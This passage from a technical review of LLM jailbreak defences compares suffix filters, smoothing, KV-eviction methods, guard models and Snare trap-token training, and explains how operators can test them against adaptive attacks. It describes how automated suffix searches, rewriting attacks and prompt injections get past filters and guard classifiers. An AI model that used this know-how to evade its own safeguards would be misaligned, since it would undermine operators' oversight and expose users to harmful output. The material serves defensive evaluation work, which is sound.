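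In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests, using attacks that could adapt to the target's replies. He counted an answer as harmful only if at least four of five judge models agreed.

| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates and encodings | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not tested |
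| One persuasive rewrite, no feedback | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Repeated rewriting with a search tree (TAP) | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

The fixed templates, including ciphers and well-known role-plays, had almost stopped working. Rewriting the request in ordinary language succeeded far more often, and those prompts contain no separate string for a filter to remove. The comparison between versions is less certain, because Franco used a different attacking model for Fable 5.1. His attacker had access only to the models' text replies, so he ran no gradient search. He also didn't try suffixes found on open models, which Zou and colleagues used to attack closed models in 2023.

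Stronger safeguards have gaps too. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states that the institute found vulnerabilities in every system it tested. The effort experts needed to find them had risen steeply, with a 40-fold difference between two models released six months apart. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Automated search is therefore still a threat to frontier models, whether or not gibberish suffixes still work.

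These tests show that attackers have other options that a suffix filter wouldn't affect. None of them measures a GCG-type suffix against a current closed model, so they aren't evidence that such suffixes have stopped working. For a company offering a closed model, such a filter covers only one of many routes, and probably not the easiest. It is more useful to an operator of an open model, whose attackers can run the original search directly.

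### Coverage by attack family

In the table, "strong" means the defence stopped or flagged most of the attacks. "Partial" means it stopped some, or caught most only by also flagging many harmless prompts. "Weak" means it had little or no reliable effect, and "mixed" means test results conflict. "Pooled" means researchers tested the attack only as part of a larger set, without separate results. "Unclear" means the available figures don't isolate the defence's effect. "Not tested" means the studies discussed for that defence give no result for the attack.

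| Defence | Gibberish suffix | Fluent suffix | Semantic | In-context | Encoding | Split request | Harmful fine-tuning | Adversarial image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filters | Strong | Partial | Weak | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| CPD Online | Partial | Partial | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
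| Adversarial Suffix Filtering | Strong | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Erase-and-check | Strong | Strong, by proof | Weak | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| SmoothLLM | Strong | Not tested | Mixed | Pooled | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Semantic Smoothing | Strong | Not tested | Weak | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
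| Self-Denoised Smoothing | Unclear | Not tested | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Hijacking suppression | Partial | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Attention Sharpening | Partial | Not tested | Pooled | Pooled | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Token Highlighter | Pooled | Not tested | Pooled | Pooled | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
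| AttentionSwitch | Strong | Unclear | Strong | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| RobustKV | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Mixed | Not tested |
| Memory-saving compression | Partial | Can backfire | Mixed | Can backfire | Mixed | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| AnchorKV | Not tested | Strong | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
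| Sequential monitor | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Weak | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gradient Token Masking | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Strong |

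## How to test a filter before relying on it, and what to combine it with

Operators have to test a filter on their own model and traffic because they can't choose one from published results. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate AI safety, finds no basis for a general ranking of jailbreak defences, because papers differ in the access and budget they give the attacker.

The evaluation in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) is a useful template. It runs each defence once on every prompt in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. An attacker then revises the prompts over up to ten attempts, and a final run on harmless prompts counts false refusals. One classifier scores all the answers. Before running these tests, an operator has to decide which attackers to defend against, measure how often they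 succeed without a defence, and check that the classifier is reliable.

### Fixing the threat

A test needs to specify which requests the attacker sends, what they can see, and how many attempts they get. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) distinguishes three levels of access: the model's weights and gradients, its output probabilities, or only the text it writes. Anyone who serves an open model should assume the first level. Attackers can also download a published filter and practise on it.

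Researchers disagree about how much computation a test should allow the attacker. Jain and colleagues propose limiting the attacker to a fixed number of model evaluations, since searching for text takes a lot of computation and a defence that greatly increases the amount needed is useful. Nasr and colleagues reject such limits, and wouldn't call a defence secure if a cluster of GPUs could defeat it in a day. An operator can use both ideas by recording the success rate after 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 attempts. If the rate is still rising at 1,000 attempts, the test was too short.

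Testing a filter with a small attack budget is hard to justify, because some attacks are very cheap. Robey (2024) reports in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* that PAIR took 34 seconds and about $0.03 on average to find a successful jailbreak. Shi and colleagues spent less than $10 on a highly successful prompt injection against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### Measuring the undefended model

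GCG's success rate without a defence varies widely between studies. Ma and colleagues measured 54% on Llama-2-7B-Chat, while Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Snare*, measured 7% on LLaMA-3-8B. Even on the same model, Vicuna-13B, Du and colleagues found 71% and the SmoothLLM experiments found 98%. Part of that gap is probably due to how each study judged success. Du and colleagues counted only answers that got GPT-4o's top score, whereas the SmoothLLM researchers counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase.

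A test reveals little about a filter if the attack rarely succeeds without it. Du and colleagues tried a perplexity filter on 100 requests per model. It cut GCG's success rate from 71% to 9% on Vicuna-13B and from 7% to 3% on LLaMA-3-8B. The Vicuna result is strong evidence that the filter works. The LLaMA-3 drop is only four requests and could easily be chance, although the filter may recognise the suffixes just as well there. Reporting only the final rates would make the filter look better on LLaMA-3.

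An operator should choose attacks that often succeed against the undefended model, and test that model several times with the same settings as the defended one. In the 2026 audit of semantic jailbreaks, the attack success rate on Phi-4 fell from 24% to 11% when a perplexity detector was added, even though the detector never flagged a prompt.

### Choosing a judge

A judge that looks only for stock refusal phrases overstates attack success when a defence garbles the prompt, because it counts nonsensical replies as successful attacks. If 100 attacked prompts produce 60 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 30 nonsensical replies, the judge gives an attack success rate of 40%, when the true rate is 10%. It can also understate the rate by counting a reply as a refusal when the model apologises and then gives the harmful answer.

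Some defences exploit attacks' reliance on refusal keywords to judge success. Snare trains a model to give harmless replies that contain no refusal, so that such an attack stops early. When Du and colleagues ran AutoDAN against the trained models, its false success rate was 100% on Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B and 96% on Vicuna-13B. An evaluator using the same keywords would have counted these false successes as failures of the defence.

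Model-based judges are better but still make mistakes. If the true success rate is t, the judge recognises a share s of the successes, and it wrongly counts a share f of the failures, the measured rate is:

m = t · s + (1 − t) · f

If the judge catches 90% of real successes (s = 0.9) and wrongly counts 5% of failed attacks as successes (f = 0.05), a true success rate t of 2% gives a measured rate m of 6.7%, and most of the measured successes are the judge's errors. The operator can correct for this with t = (m − f) / (s − f), but has to measure f on answers given with the defence switched on, because a judge that rarely mislabels a clear refusal may do much worse on a rambling reply.

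Robey's thesis describes a way to measure these errors. It compares six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts who labelled 100 prompts and responses. An operator can do the same with its own outputs, including garbled and irrelevant ones. Attackers can also optimise against the judge, so Nasr and colleagues checked all their successful attacks by hand.

### Holding back attack methods

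The operator should keep some attack methods out of development and report results for each method separately, as in the tests of CPD.

A filter's average effect can be misleading because the filter may stop some attacks and do nothing against others. In Du and colleagues' comparison, a perplexity filter reduced the average success rate from 53% to 36% across five suffix attacks and three models. It stopped most GCG attacks on Vicuna and Qwen but had no effect on AutoDAN or JSAA on any of the models. JSAA, which finds suffixes by local search, still succeeded 77% to 94% of the time.

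### Measuring harm to ordinary use

The harmless test set should resemble the service's real traffic, with separate results for code, mathematics, other languages, long pasted documents and innocent questions about dangerous subjects. If a filter deletes text or evicts tokens, the operator has to compare the answers with and without the filter as well as count refusals.

The choice of harmless text can greatly affect a filter's measured false-positive rate. When Shi and colleagues tested a classifier for prompt injections, it wrongly flagged 82.1% of harmless cases with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 31.1% with Pro. The test used spam emails, which often resemble the policy-violating content that the classifier's developers had fine-tuned it to recognise. It might have done much better on ordinary work email, but an operator whose users ask for inbox summaries would still have to deal with spam.

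A small test can't establish a low false positive rate. If a filter flags none of 300 harmless prompts, the operator can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms.

### How many alarms are real

The earlier example of a filter that catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless prompts assumed one attack in 1,000 prompts. With one in 10,000, a million prompts contain 100 attacks, of which the filter catches 95. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless prompts. The share of alarms that are real is:

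95 / (95 + 9,999) = 0.94%

More than 99% of the prompts the filter flags are harmless. Catching all 100 attacks would barely change this. For half the flagged prompts to be attacks, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, or roughly one in 10,500 harmless prompts.

A filter's precision in use can be much lower than its published precision because test sets contain so many attacks. Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested the first version of Llama Guard, Meta's guard model, on 17,297 prompts, 4.2% of them attacks. It caught 85% of the attacks and had a precision of 77%, so about three alarms in four were real. These figures imply a false positive rate of about 1.1%. If only one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 0.8%.

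A second check on the flagged prompts helps a great deal if its errors differ from the first filter's. Suppose it detects 90% of the attacks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless prompts. About 86 attacks and 100 harmless prompts remain flagged, so 46% of the final alarms are real. But the first filter selects unusual prompts, which the second check may also tend to flag. If it wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones, only 8% of the final alarms are real. The operator should therefore measure the second check's errors on prompts that the first filter has flagged.

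### Testing an attacker who knows the defence

Jain and colleagues tested adaptive attacks on perplexity filters in 2023. The plain filter failed almost completely against a version of GCG adapted to it. The windowed filter did better, letting through only about 20% of the attacks. In the most effective variant, 52% of the attacks worked on the model and 32% passed the windowed filter, so at most 32% could have done both. Jain and colleagues found this encouraging because GCG had difficulty producing suffixes that did both, but they thought stronger optimisers might succeed.

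In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. Four of the defences were filters for prompt injections. Their search-based attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard.

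In a competition with more than 500 participants, people together found a successful attack in every one of a selected set of cases. Automated search succeeded 69% of the time on the same set. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence of safety, so operators should also give skilled people the details of the defence and time to try to break it.

Shi and colleagues compared attacks prepared against an undefended Gemini 2.0 with attacks adapted to each defence. The table gives the best success rate among three methods of prompt injection:

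| Defence | Attacks not adapted | Adapted attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, 1% false positives | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Marking untrusted text (spotlighting) | 75.2% | 82.4% |
| Examples of injections in the prompt | 67.6% | 98.4% |
| Model checks its own response | 44.2% | 66.2% |
| Classifier that reads the retrieved text | 68.2% | 14.8% |
| Warning at the end of the prompt | 5.8% | 10.8% |
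| Classifier that reads only the user's request and the response | 0.4% | 3.0% |

Adapting the attack usually helped, but against two of these defences the adapted attacks did worse. Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence gives the search a poor signal while leaving the model vulnerable to attacks prepared elsewhere. Against the classifier that reads the retrieved text, the adapted attacks succeeded 14.8% of the time and the others 68.2%, so a tester who ran only the adapted attacks would have underestimated the risk. The operator should run both kinds and use the higher success rate.

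Old attacks can also make a new model look much safer than it is. Prompts that succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 succeeded only 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained to resist injections. New attacks prepared against Gemini 2.5 reached a 94.6% success rate in one scenario.

Some recent papers report better results for their own defences. In *SelfGrader* (2026), a search for suffixes that fool the proposed detector found none. In *GuardrailAgent* (2026), prompts rewritten to evade one component got past it more often, but the whole system's detection rate rose. These results are encouraging, but they come from the defences' developers, who tried only a few kinds of attack. Many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues later broke had also looked strong in their developers' tests.

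*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* also measures how much an attacker gains from reading the model's replies. It repeats the attack on a sample of 100 harmful requests, telling the attacker only that each attempt failed, and compares the success rates. The difference can help an operator decide how much to reveal when a filter blocks something.

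### The dilemma that eviction poses for attackers

RobustKV's developers argue that a request with enough attention to survive eviction is also easier for the model to recognise and refuse. The argument is about a product of two probabilities. At a given level of attention a, let S(a) be the chance that enough of the request survives eviction, and C(a) the chance that the model complies when it does:

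attack success = S(a) · C(a)

As attention rises, S goes up and C goes down. Suppose S is 0.1 and C is 0.9 at low attention, so the attack succeeds 9% of the time. At high attention, S is 0.95 and C is 0.05, so it succeeds about 5% of the time. But if S is 0.6 and C is 0.5 somewhere in between, it succeeds 30% of the time. The dilemma protects the model only if C has already fallen close to zero by the time S starts to rise, and this has to be tested by experiment.

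Ni and Lao, who developed AnchorKV, object that an adaptive attacker can influence attention rank. AnchorKV also uses a harm score based on the tokens' key vectors, which they say frees it from the dilemma. This is partly convincing for suffix attacks, because a suffix can change how much attention the preceding request receives but can't change the request's keys, and so can't change its harm score.

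However, attackers can also change the request's wording or what comes before it, and AnchorKV still uses attention for part of its ranking. Ni and Lao's objection to RobustKV and their claim about AnchorKV are both arguments rather than results of attacks. An operator should test both defences by attacking the model with eviction switched on.

### What each defence needs

An operator can rule out many defences before testing them, because they need access or computing time that the operator doesn't have.

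| Defence | Access | Extra computation for each prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Text | One pass through a scoring model |
| Adversarial Suffix Filtering | Text | One pass through two small models |
| Erase-and-check, suffix mode | Text | d + 1 checks by the safety filter |
| SmoothLLM | Text | One full answer for each altered copy |
| Guard model | Text | One call to a second model |
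| CPD Online | Token probabilities | Almost none |
| Hijacking suppression, Attention Sharpening, AttentionSwitch | Model internals | No extra passes |
| Token Highlighter | Model internals and gradients | One forward and one backward pass |
| RobustKV | Model internals | A second pass over the prompt |
| AnchorKV | Model internals | A harm score for each token at one layer |
| Snare | Training access | Almost none |

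Du and colleagues measured the average delay for several of these defences. The perplexity filter took 0.09 seconds and Llama Guard took about 0.4 seconds. WildGuard, another guard model, took about 2.3 seconds. GuardReasoner, which reasons before it decides, took 10 to 12 seconds, and SmoothLLM took 39 seconds. In this test, attacks succeeded 25% to 26% of the time with Llama Guard, compared with 0% to 1% with the slower WildGuard and GuardReasoner. WildGuard needed about 29 GB of GPU memory.

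The user may not have to wait for all of this time. Shi and colleagues point out that a classifier can run while the main model generates its answer, and the service can discard the answer if the classifier raises an alarm. A defence that changes the prompt has to finish before the main model can start, so a deletion filter adds its whole processing time to the wait, even if it uses less computation than a guard model.

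### CPD as a gate for a guard model

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested CPD as a gate for Llama Guard on their stream of 17,297 prompts, in which every attack used an optimised suffix. The service blocked a prompt only if CPD sent it to Llama Guard and Llama Guard judged it unsafe.

At the threshold with the best F1 score, CPD reduced guard calls by 22.3% for the first version of Llama Guard and 16.7% for the second. The first version took 0.55 seconds per prompt, so skipping 22.3% of the calls lowers the average to about 0.43 seconds. A higher threshold avoided 42.2% and 33.8% of the calls, with F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.73. The guards alone scored 0.81 and 0.73, so skipping these calls did not lower the F1 score. The best windowed perplexity gates avoided only 18.2% and 13.5% of the calls at similar F1 scores.

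The savings could be different on ordinary traffic. The gate also has a serious drawback that won't show up in a test that uses only suffix attacks. The guard never checks a prompt that CPD classifies as normal, and CPD may well classify a role-play in plain English that way. If the guard alone would catch 80% of role-plays, and CPD let 22.3% of them skip the guard, the same share as for all prompts in the test, the system would catch only 62%.

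A gate of this kind makes sense if suffixes are the main threat, or if another check already covers semantic jailbreaks. Otherwise, it is safer to run a fast guard on every prompt and use CPD to decide which ones also go to a slower, better guard. The operator can monitor either arrangement by sending a small random sample of the skipped prompts to the slower guard and counting how many it flags.

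### Classifiers in deployed systems

Google DeepMind's report on Gemini describes the kind of layered system that large developers use. The public version of Gemini 2.0 has guardrails between the user and the model's raw output, and Shi and colleagues recommend combining them with training that makes the model itself more resistant. In the scenario where attacks on Gemini 2.5 succeeded 94.6% of the time, adding a warning to the prompt reduced this to 6.2%. With the same warning, attacks on the less resistant Gemini 2.0 succeeded 10.8% of the time. In this scenario, the warning provides most of the protection and training adds a smaller amount.

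These layers add different amounts of computation. According to Shi and colleagues, describing injections in the prompt takes 88 tokens, and each example adds another 100 to 200. Marking untrusted text adds 100 to 200 tokens in typical use. Paraphrasing retrieved text requires a full call to another model before the main one can start. A check on the output can run only after the main model has generated an answer, so it doesn't save the computation used on answers it blocks.

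Two filters that read the same prompt may fail on the same attacks. If each misses 10% of attacks independently, together they miss 1%, but an attacker can search for a prompt that passes both. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded against several guardrails combined, though they consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers. If either filter can block a prompt, two filters that each wrongly flag 1% of harmless prompts will together block up to 2%.

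Combining checks at different stages is more promising. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) divides defences into training, input guards, changes to the prompt, interventions inside the model, revision of the answer, and output guards. A suffix filter could check the input, while an output guard checks for harmful answers however the attacker obtained them. The output guard could catch a successful role-play attack that the suffix filter could not detect.

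*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* argues that an output guard is harder to defeat if it reads the answer in a separate context, where the attacker's text can't influence it. Shi and colleagues' results support a similar idea, since their most robust classifier never saw the attacker's email. But many output guards, including Llama Guard, read the prompt and answer together. In Du and colleagues' comparison, running Llama Guard after the answer instead of before it lowered the average attack success rate only from 26% to 25%.

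A guard that checks only the answer lacks useful context, because the same chemical instructions can be harmless in one conversation and dangerous in another. An attacker may also get the model to write its answer in code. An operator could run the guard both with and without the prompt and measure how many false positives the second check adds.

### Training a model to expose suffix searches

Snare changes the model so that a search for a suffix either fails or leaves a recognisable trace. Du and colleagues choose 100 "trap tokens" that rarely appear in ordinary text and fine-tune a small set of added weights. The training makes suffixes with trap tokens look attractive to an attacker's search, while keeping harmful answers to them unlikely. A simple filter then computes the share of trap tokens in each prompt:

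trace score = number of trap tokens / number of tokens in the prompt

The filter flags a prompt if its score exceeds the 80th percentile for harmless text. Most harmless prompts contain no trap tokens, so this threshold is probably zero, and one trap token is enough to flag a prompt. On harmless text, the filter flagged 0.23% of inputs for Qwen and LLaMA-3 and 4.95% for Vicuna, well below the 20% one might expect from an 80th-percentile threshold.

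Across five attacks and three models, the average attack success rate fell from 53% to 8.27%. Tracing reduces it to 1% if the service blocks every flagged prompt. Most of the protection therefore comes from making the search fail. Du and colleagues traced 109 of the 124 successful jailbreaks (87.9%), but 91 of those 109 came from a single method, Transfer. For the other four methods, they traced 18 of 33, including only four of nine for GCG.

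Ordinary refusal training with the same harmful requests protected models much less than Snare did. On Qwen, AutoDAN succeeded 61% of the time before that training and 62% after it, while no untraced AutoDAN attack succeeded against Snare. Snare also reduced PAIR's average success rate from 17% to 6%, although tracing doesn't apply to such attacks. LLaMA-3 lost little general ability, but Vicuna's MMLU score fell from 54.6% to 50.4%, more than the "minimal utility loss" that Du and colleagues claim.

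Tracing works only if the operator sees the prompts, so it doesn't help against someone who runs a downloaded model privately. That person could also remove the added weights if the developer distributes them separately. Snare is better suited to a company that hosts its own fine-tuned version of an open model. In Du and colleagues' tests, suffixes prepared on the original models stopped working on the versions trained with Snare.

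Snare also held up in the adaptive tests. On Qwen, GCG never succeeded, even when the attacker knew every trap token and ran the search for 4,000 steps. But without a defence, GCG had succeeded on Qwen only 28% of the time, compared with 89% for Transfer and 94% for JSAA. JSAA was also the only one of the five attacks to produce untraced jailbreaks on Qwen under Snare (5%), so an adaptive version of JSAA would be a much harder test.
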